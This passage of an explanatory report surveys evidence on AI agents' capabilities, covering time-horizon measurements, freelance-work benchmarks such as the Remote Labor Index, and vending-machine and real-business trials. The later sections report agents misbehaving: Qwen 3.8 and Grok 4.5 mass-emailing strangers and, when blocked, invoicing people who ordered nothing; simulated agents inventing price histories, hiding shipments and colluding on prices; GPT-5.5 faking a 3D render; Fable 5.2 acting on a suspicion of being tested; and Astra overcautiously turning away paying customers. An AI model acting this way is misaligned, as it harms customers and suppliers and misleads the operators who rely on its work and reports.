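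Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table is consistent with this, but the 50% horizon rose faster, doubling about every five months. Like the Princeton group's results, that would mean agents are completing more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The change in what researchers delegate could also explain the pattern.

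### Three objections

In an addendum to the essay, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI might not be the ideal measure. This objection somewhat weakens the figure of 26.7 hours. To get there from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, the 80% horizon would have had to double roughly every month and a half. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have been about 4.5 hours on 1 September. That is still 22 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, but much less than the headline ratio of 133, which relies on ECI.

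Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. Anthropic would need a lead of about 15 months to close a 20-fold gap at METR's rate. Using a different measure, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure therefore can't show how often Claude would have finished alone.

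METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the benchmarks it used also consist of clearly defined tasks. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions from that assessment irresponsible and wants the company to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to find a bug in code that has none. METR's suite mostly avoids this because people have completed many of its tasks. If a share u of real tasks is impossible, the success rate on a task of human length t is

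(1 − u) × σ(β(log h − log t))

where h and β now describe the possible tasks only. With u at 20%, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of tasks. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for this raises the 80% horizon on possible tasks from 16 minutes to 44. If 40% were impossible, it would be about 2.4 hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap only if they were very common, or if OpenAI's researchers gave agents the problems they had already failed to solve themselves.

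A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could matter more. The people METR times are new to the code. In METR's original 2025 paper, Kwa, West and colleagues found that on a small set of problems from METR's own software, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that means a researcher who knows the project, a 16-minute task by OpenAI's measure could take 80 minutes to almost 5 hours by METR's. The upper end would nearly close the gap at 80%. If the classifier estimates a newcomer's time, no correction is needed.

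The success rates differ too. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. A researcher may step in because the agent has gone wrong, or because they are impatient or have changed the plan. In METR's tests, the agent keeps going and can try to fix its mistakes.

### Two very large rewrites

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude moved Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising. That seems surprising for an agent that can be trusted alone for only minutes of work.

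*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

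Both projects are real work, and both are far longer than any horizon METR has measured. They are also the kind of work that METR's progress report says suits agents best. A rewrite starts with a working program, so most of what the new one should do is already settled. If the two versions give different results for the same input, the new one is probably wrong. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, adds another check by rejecting many kinds of memory error.

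The speed of the Bun project suggests that much of the checking was automatic. An engineer working 12 hours a day for 11 days, doing nothing else, would have had to read about 68 lines a minute to get through a program of that size once, which is too fast to review code properly. The supervisor could still inspect selected parts, decide how to divide the work and deal with the failures that the checks found. GitHub's rewrite left more time per line, and a team was available to help.

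Such checks also make it worthwhile to retry an agent that often fails, and the engineer can then work on the pieces that keep failing. A rewritten program may still contain faults that its tests don't cover.

The contribution of human steering is harder to measure. People chose to do the rewrites, picked the language and decided when the result was good enough to release. Agents at OpenAI make this kind of choice least often. In August, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text they produced. A few such decisions may take a person little time and still determine whether months of agent work are useful. Measuring their effect would require repeating a rewrite with the same tests and no supervisor.

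The rewrites therefore don't refute Naam, who is writing about what agents complete alone on ordinary research tasks. But a 12-minute horizon is a poor guide to what one engineer can do with many agents and a good set of tests.

### The measurement that would settle it

OpenAI already has much of what a decisive study would need. It could randomly sample tasks from its researchers' work before anyone decided which ones suited an agent. It would then time two people on each task, one who knows the project and one who is new to it. This would also reveal many of the impossible tasks. Agents would then attempt every task several times without interruption, and again with a supervisor, and the company would record how many minutes the supervisor spent helping.

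Where automated tests exist, they would be used to score the results. The colleagues who needed the work would also judge whether they could use it without changes, not knowing whether a person or an agent had done it. METR could run the same agents on its own suite in the same month and calculate horizons from both sets of tasks, using the newcomers' times.

If the two horizons were within a factor of two or three of each other, differences in timing and task choice would explain most of Naam's gap. If the agents still did 20 times worse on real work under automatic scoring, the tasks would be the cause, probably because they are vaguer or depend on knowledge the agents lack. If the agents passed the automated tests but their colleagues rejected the work, the scoring would be the cause. Repeating the study every few months would show whether horizons on real work double as fast as METR's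 do.

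## Can agents do paid work to a client's standard?

Researchers can test agents on real freelance projects, for which a client wrote a brief, a professional delivered the work and, in most cases, the client paid. They can give an agent the same brief and judge whether a client would have accepted its work. In July 2026, the best agent met that standard on about one project in six. In October 2025, when the Remote Labor Index (RLI) introduced this test across many kinds of work, the best agent met it on one in forty.

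### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, built the *Remote Labor Index* together (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They discarded projects that had missing material, required dealing with the client, or had files an evaluator could not open in a web browser. The final set had 240 projects, including a few from other sources.

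Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the work the professional delivered. In one, the client supplies pictures of a pair of earbuds and wants 3D models and five short animations that show off their features. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. At the prices the professionals reported, the whole set is worth $143,991.

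The agent gets the brief and the input files, and it cannot ask questions. Evaluators compare the files it hands in with the professional's and give a score from 1 to 3. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject the agent's work. A 2 means the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it. A 3 means it is also better overall. Three people evaluate each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

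The researchers first tried a checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Similarly, code in METR's review could pass every test and still be unfit to use.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Almost all the early work was bad, though, and evaluators who rejected 97% of it at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. More usefully, the researchers re-examined every acceptance, and two of them re-marked a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample that small, the evaluators could still have wrongly rejected up to 5.8% of projects, so the best early agent's true success rate could have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

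### From 2.5% to about 16%

| Agent | Result published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which first gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. Import AI (2026) and others reported that number. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists 15.8%.

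These percentages are based on small numbers of completed projects. Manus completed 6, GPT-5.5 completed 15 and Opus 4.8 completed 20, so Opus 4.8 could rank above GPT-5.5 by chance. Fable 5's lead is hard to attribute to chance, although a standard 95% interval for its score is wide, from about 12% to 22%.

The test setup changed along with the models. In 2025, the researchers' computer-use scaffold stopped after an hour by default, and agents spent an average of $2.34 per project. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor where needed. The Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added a second agent that criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

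The Center for AI Safety did not run an older model in the new set-up, so the scaffold's exact contribution is unknown. The best available comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same scaffold. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher, which is about two-thirds of the rise since Opus 4.6. This comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token. The other 4.2 points, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, could come from the model, the scaffold or both.

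An earlier upgrade suggests that scaffolds alone don't achieve much. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the index's researchers added software and extended the time limit before they tested Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

Newer models may do considerably better, but the index has been slow to include them. When Yanakiev checked the leaderboard on 7 September for *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (2026), the top score was still 15.8%. Other tests of professional work include later models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which ranks models by comparing their work in pairs, rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 points and Fable 5.1, an update of Fable 5, at 1767. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 99-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. That is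 a clear improvement, but the ratings don't measure how many more projects a client would accept.

### What fails and what succeeds

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written comments on roughly 400 pieces of work from the 2025 agents. Some pieces had several faults.

| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
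| Missing parts | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Broken or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency between parts | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A program can detect an empty file or a video of the wrong length, so a better scaffold should remove many such faults. Poor visual quality is harder to fix because the agent has to see what is wrong with its own work. In July 2026, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client would reject all of them.

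GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom design had a more worrying fault. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of from the model. A client who looked only at the picture might accept the work and not discover the problem until a builder needed the model.

The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing music, designed logos and advertisements, and wrote reports and code for interactive charts. These tasks mainly involve processing text or sound, or generating a single image. Architecture and game development require an agent to inspect something visual or interactive and correct its faults.

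Agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. A skilled person may quickly transcribe a piece of music that an agent can't, while an agent can finish in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. To choose suitable jobs, an operator therefore needs a record of results for each kind of work.

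### Why other professional tests give higher scores

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, its work matched or beat a human expert's work 84.9% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, falls between the two. Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
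|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Past freelance projects | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Usual output | Video, images, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Scoring | People compare with a professional's work | People compare with an expert's work | AI applies a checklist |
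| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The type of output probably accounts for much of the gap. In one GDPval task, the agent prepares a spreadsheet price quotation for medical equipment, using a price list and health standards it can look up. Language models are good at finding, combining and writing up information, but much worse at operating a 3D modelling program and judging the result by eye. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are also bigger, and one bad file can spoil the rest of the work.

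The 15.8% score also depends on the choice of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because agents could already do many such projects, so including them would have revealed little about agents' limits. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress. They also left out tutoring, customer service and project management, and including them would probably have lowered the score. The score is therefore not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

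APEX-Agents is harder than its short tasks suggest. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using files it must find among material about an unrelated client and other countries' laws. Mercor's experts also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so the tasks may not be typical of the professions. By contrast, about 5% of GDPval's tasks have become easier, because they require an analysis of a period that was in the future when the experts wrote them, and an agent can now look up what happened.

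Different scoring methods also make the percentages hard to compare. GDPval's experts choose the version they prefer, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether they judge as a paying customer would or go by superficial qualities. An expert might prefer a well-presented price quote with the wrong price. The Remote Labor Index has the same weakness in principle, but its evaluators have to decide whether a client would accept the work.

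### Whether a high score would mean an automated job

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they argue that even a very high score would not show that agents could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of files, whereas an office worker has to find out what a colleague really wants, follow company policy, manage several tasks at once and respond to comments. Removing private information from the test files may also have made them simpler than the originals.

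They predict that high-scoring agents would change these jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

This argument is strongest for GDPval and APEX-Agents, which take single tasks out of long-term jobs. Freelancers sell finished projects, often to people they have never met, and Brand and Burnham accept that a tidy brief is more realistic for that kind of work. An agent that scored 90% on the Remote Labor Index could replace much of the production work in those 23 categories of freelancing, but it might not be able to run a freelancer's business.

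### The value of completed projects and actual income

The Remote Labor Index reports "dollars earned", the total price of the projects an agent completed, but nobody pays the agent. In 2025, Manus "earned" $1,720 of the possible $143,991. It completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value because they were worth about $290 each, less than half the average.

The index has another measure, the saving from using an agent wherever it does acceptable work for less than the professional's price. The calculation ignores the cost of failed attempts, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects the agent would complete. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, use a more realistic formula for the expected value of an attempt:

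sV − c

Here s is the probability of success, V is the value of the finished job and c is the cost of trying. With Fable 5's success rate, an attempt at a $200 project is worth 0.158 × $200, or about $32, before costs. Many attempts presumably cost less than the $150 limit. But an operator who took on every kind of project would lose money on the typical project if attempts cost more than $32 on average. Taking only logo and sound editing projects would improve the odds of success.

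Someone also has to review the agents' work to find the acceptable projects. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece. If about one attempt in six succeeds, a single reviewer would need 72 minutes to find each acceptable project. The evaluators also had a professional's version to compare with, which the operator of a real business wouldn't have.

AI models can't yet replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate on earlier agents matched the human evaluators'. But it accepted far too much work from newer agents, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, of which people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had accepted everything that people did, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted would have been unacceptable to them. It is still useful for tracking progress because it ranked the models in nearly the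 right order.

If the operator sent everything to clients unchecked, they would reject about five of Fable 5's submissions for every one they accepted. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a freelance market for agents, shows why rejections matter. Clients can't see a worker's true ability before hiring, so they rely on reputation, and each result affects who gets the next job. A freelancer may accept badly paid work at first to build up good reviews. None of the three benchmarks measures these effects of reputation, or an agent's ability to find clients, agree on a price, handle requests for changes and collect payment.

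### Agents on freelance platforms

Yi and colleagues at Upwork tested agents on work more typical of a freelance platform. They took 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid for and had experienced freelancers turn each one into a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements. An agent completed a job only if it met every requirement the freelancers had marked as critical or important.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback |
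|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

GPT-5 scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so simpler jobs and checklist scoring make a large difference. The agents also appear to have received the checklist with the job, which no ordinary client would supply. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that work can meet a checklist without satisfying a client, who may also care about taste, polish and communication. The jobs cost less than $500 each, and such jobs make up less than 6% of Upwork's volume, according to VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners but fail*.

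Upwork advertises the result as an increase of up to 70% in completed jobs when people work with agents. That is a relative increase, equal to about 14 percentage points for GPT-5. The experiment had no group of agents that tried again without feedback, so it can't show how much the feedback itself helped. If attempts were independent, a second try alone would have raised GPT-5's rate to 35%, slightly more than it reached with an expert's comments. Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, though, so the comments probably did help. Upwork also has a commercial interest in finding that clients still need freelancers.

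All these jobs were old, and the agents weren't paid for them. The evidence from live paid work is anecdotal. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an agent on dealwork, a job board where agents and people bid for the same jobs. The agent won seven contracts and received $14.99, then lost $12.60 of that in disputes, leaving $2.39 before the cost of running the model. Another board, TaskMarket, showed 32,000 agents online but only about $2,400 in payments since it opened. Both markets are tiny and new, so they are poor evidence of what a capable agent could earn from ordinary clients.

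OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, examines demand for human freelancers. It found that clients' demands are shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Like other larger studies of freelancing, it doesn't measure whether agents can do paid work to a client's standard.

For now, agents' work probably reaches most clients through a person. In a survey for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 79% of freelancers said they used AI in their work. Among clients, 81% encouraged some use of AI, but only about 5% wanted AI to do the whole job. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 64 clients, so the 5% may be three people. A freelancer who uses an agent can discard its failures before the client sees them, and the client still has someone to ask for changes or a refund.

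## Can agents run a business at a profit?

Agents regularly make a profit in simulated businesses, where a program supplies the demand, but they have mostly lost money when the money and customers were real. A real business has to find its own customers, whereas a freelance project comes with a client and a brief. In a trial that ended in early December 2026, three leading models ran five businesses each, and all 15 lost money.

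### A simulated vending machine

The best-known simulation comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts agents in charge of businesses and studies what they do. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

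The simulation also includes suppliers that overcharge or try to swap the goods, late deliveries, trusted firms that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agents that do best keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The record has risen by about $822 a month, although newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, but the margin of error on that average was about $2,100.

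### Why a simulated profit may not transfer

In the simulation, the program generates sales if an agent stocks popular drinks at a sensible price, so the agent never has to make customers aware of its machine. A new business on the internet has to find its own customers, and it may not get sales even if its products and prices are good.

The score also leaves out the cost of inference. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). At that price, the output alone would cost $2,400 to $4,000. Subtracting this would still leave GPT-6 Astra's balance well above zero, but a weaker agent could lose most of its profit.

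Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described an example in November, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and mistook a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and ranked 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, because Andon Labs designed the suppliers to cheat and fail. But those suspicions make the score a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 would run a real shop.

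### Shops with real customers

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and took orders for several weeks. According to IntuitionLabs, Claudius lost money at first because of a badly designed discount scheme and other errors. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers.

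Anthropic then moved to newer Claude models, gave the agent better records of its stock and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added a second agent as chief executive. Anthropic said that by December 2025, weeks with a negative margin had become rare. It credited the required checks more than the chief executive, which approved most of the generous deals it was supposed to prevent.

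A newspaper tried a similar pair of agents in its office, one to run a kiosk and one to act as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Adding a second agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the business will control its spending.

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. It gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which signed a lease, bargained with suppliers and hired staff for a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, according to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona took over a café, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described strong sales after two weeks. Those sales may not mean a profit once rent and wages are paid, and some customers may come out of curiosity about the manager. ZenML's *Real-World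 AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and vulnerability to manipulation among the problems found in Andon's deployments.

### Bottleneck Labs' trials

Shops like these attract people who pass by or work in the building. Bottleneck Labs, a startup, tested whether agents could find customers online. In July 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simple iPhone app that was already on sale, along with $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The startup's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent, called Saul, brought in no revenue and that the number of users rose from 61 to 66.

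Saul made several sensible changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors blocked its adverts on Apple's and Meta's services. With time running out, it ordered 50 paid testers for $99.50 and designed the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

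Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. Only $99.50 left Saul's accounts, so most of the rest presumably went on inference. The company also admits that some obstacles came from its own set-up. For example, the bank's virtual card system was broken, and the company had not tested it properly.

The company repeated the experiment on a larger scale in August and published the results in September as *7 AI models ran real businesses*. Bottleneck Labs (2026) gave each of seven models a computer, an email address, a bank account with $300, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The agents sent 2,797 emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431, but no customer paid. The only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself. The company published the full record of the agents' actions, so outsiders can check these results.

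The seven agents spent about $360 of their $2,100. Their inference cost about another $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each started with. An agent paying for its own inference would typically have run out of money before the 72 hours ended.

These results can't be used to rank the models. Each had a single run, and Bottleneck Labs stopped Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) after discovering what they were sending to strangers.

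### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs ran a more controlled trial, called MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent could start sub-agents but could not approach strangers unasked. It had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

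Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and loss for each business. The table totals these figures by model and combines them with the revenue that Faisal reports. Spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
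| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All three | 12 | $826 | $3,568 | $2,742 | $183 |

All 12 sales came through Google adverts. Fable took $338 from two orders for funeral programmes printed or prepared the same day, but that business lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 per customer. Rescheck Desk, which sold builders the energy reports they need for permits, came closest to a working business. Its four customers paid an average of $79 each, but Fable spent about $113 to win and serve each one. The other three businesses, which offered Santa-themed products, translations and decorations, took $44 in total.

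### Adding the missing inference cost

The published losses exclude inference, and Andon Labs has not said how much it came to. Bottleneck Labs' August trial, which was almost as long, allows a rough estimate. Its agents used an average of 39 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens each. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so the same use would cost

39 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $352

per business. With that added, Fable's average loss rises from $203 to about $555. Its five businesses would have cost about $3,470 to run, or five times what customers paid.

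The true figure could be well above or below this. Providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which would reduce the cost. But the agents in MMM-Bench may have done more work than Bottleneck Labs' agents, which were idle most of the time, and that would raise it. In the July trial, Saul used 321 million input tokens in one day, which would cost almost $2,600 at Fable's full price.

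Including the missing inference costs could also change the ranking. Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable's, so Fable would have come first if Astra's inference had cost $114 more per business than Fable's. Without those costs, readers can't tell which model is the better investment.

### Why the model that sold nothing came first

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit. Since every business lost money, an agent that had kept its $1,000 and done nothing would have beaten all 15. Astra came closest to doing nothing, spending only $65 per business on adverts, and its cheapest business lost $18. Andon Labs says Astra calculated that inaction was the most profitable strategy, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

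The pessimism helped in a contest that lasted 77 hours. An owner planning to trade for a year would have more reason to advertise early, because adverts also show which products people want. Fable learned that builders would pay for energy reports, and with more time it could have dropped the funeral programmes. Astra had no sales to learn from, and the scoring did not reward learning what customers wanted.

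The order of the top two may also be due to chance. One business, Gathered Portrait, accounts for $254 of Astra's $447 loss, and the funeral programmes account for half of Fable's. Results vary so much between businesses that the $113 gap has a standard error of about $88, so the order could easily reverse if each agent ran another five businesses.

The results are also a reason for caution about the simulation. An earlier version of Astra holds the record on Vending-Bench 2, where Fable 5.2 ranked 12th. In three days of selling to real customers, Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and Astra made none. That is too short a trial to show that the simulation ranks models wrongly, but skill at dealing with wholesalers evidently doesn't guarantee skill at selling to strangers.

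### What stopped the agents

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials hardly reached anyone. The seven agents in August sent many emails and bought adverts, but the adverts appeared only 76 times and the agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors. Faisal says about 4% of clicks typically become purchases on sites run by people. At that rate, 11 visitors would produce less than half a sale, so the trial barely tested whether anyone wanted the products. MMM-Bench's agents had working access to Google's adverts, and Fable got roughly 650 clicks.

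Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into sales. At the comparison rate of 4%, it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, a gap too large to put down to luck. Lack of trust is a plausible cause, because the sites were at most three days old, had no reputation, and sold things that buyers needed to go right, such as funeral programmes. However, the 4% figure probably includes established shops, and weak products or badly aimed adverts would have the same effect.

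Trust also affected what agents could access. Websites use checks to keep out bots, and the payment and identity systems an agent needs are often designed for human users. Saul got past one bot check by being open about what it wanted. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. The founder agreed and, when the check blocked Saul, posted the message for it.

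Poor judgment wasted some of Saul's remaining opportunities. Making the app free just before the deadline might attract users, but it ended any chance of revenue. Saul also did not detect that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. Better models or simple monitoring could fix these problems, but would not make the product easier to sell.

Long idle periods are harder to interpret. Almost every agent in the August trial chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse, a model from Meta, once slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting for replies can be sensible because it adds no inference costs, but an agent with no customers or sales has little to wait for.

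Astra was too cautious. Faisal reports that it would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An operator may well want an agent to hesitate before signing contracts, but not to refuse orders it could fill.

### Dishonest shortcuts

Other agents pushed too hard for sales. In the August trial, Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider cut it off, then bought access to another provider and sent 113 more emails before that one blocked it too. It then used Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices to customers itself, to send 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices were for between $49 and $599 and totaled $12,350.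 In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to make a sale.

Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it switched to Stripe and sent $81 in invoices, all of which Bottleneck Labs cancelled.

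In both cases, the providers' limits on sending email led the agent to a worse tactic, billing people for work they hadn't ordered. Nothing in the scaffold prevented this. A rule that allowed invoices only for recorded orders would have stopped both agents, regardless of their reasoning.

Andon Labs found similar conduct in its September simulations. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a version where agents compete at the same location, three models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Some simulated profit therefore depends on conduct that could drive away a real business's suppliers or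 get it sued.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that training can reward bad behaviour while teaching models to avoid seeing themselves as bad, so they find justifications for it. Qwen's reasoning about its invoices fits that account. The instructions probably matter too. Vending-Bench 2 tells agents that only the final bank balance counts, and Bottleneck Labs just told agents to make money. Later models are not reliably more honest. Andon Labs considered Claude Opus 4.8 an improvement on its predecessors but Fable 5 a step back.

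The invoices went to real people, whereas a model in a simulation might cheat because it has guessed that nobody will suffer. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited contact, and the misconduct reported there was milder. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. The comparison can't show how much the ban helped, because the models and the rules both differed from those in Bottleneck Labs' trial.

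### How close profit is

According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's accounts give some support to this. For adverts to pay, a business needs

r × v > c

where r is the share of clicks that lead to a sale, v is the average value of a sale, and c is the cost per click. With all of Fable's spending counted as part of c, the figures are 1.7%, $63 and $2.64. Each click therefore brought in about $1.08. If Fable had converted 4% of clicks, each would have brought in $2.54, only ten cents short of breaking even.

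Including inference, estimated at $352 per business, roughly doubles the cost per click to about $5.40, and Fable would need to convert about 8.5% of clicks. It could also charge more, find cheaper adverts or spread setup costs over more customers. Falling inference prices would help as well, and Fable 5.2 is already considerably cheaper than the version before it.

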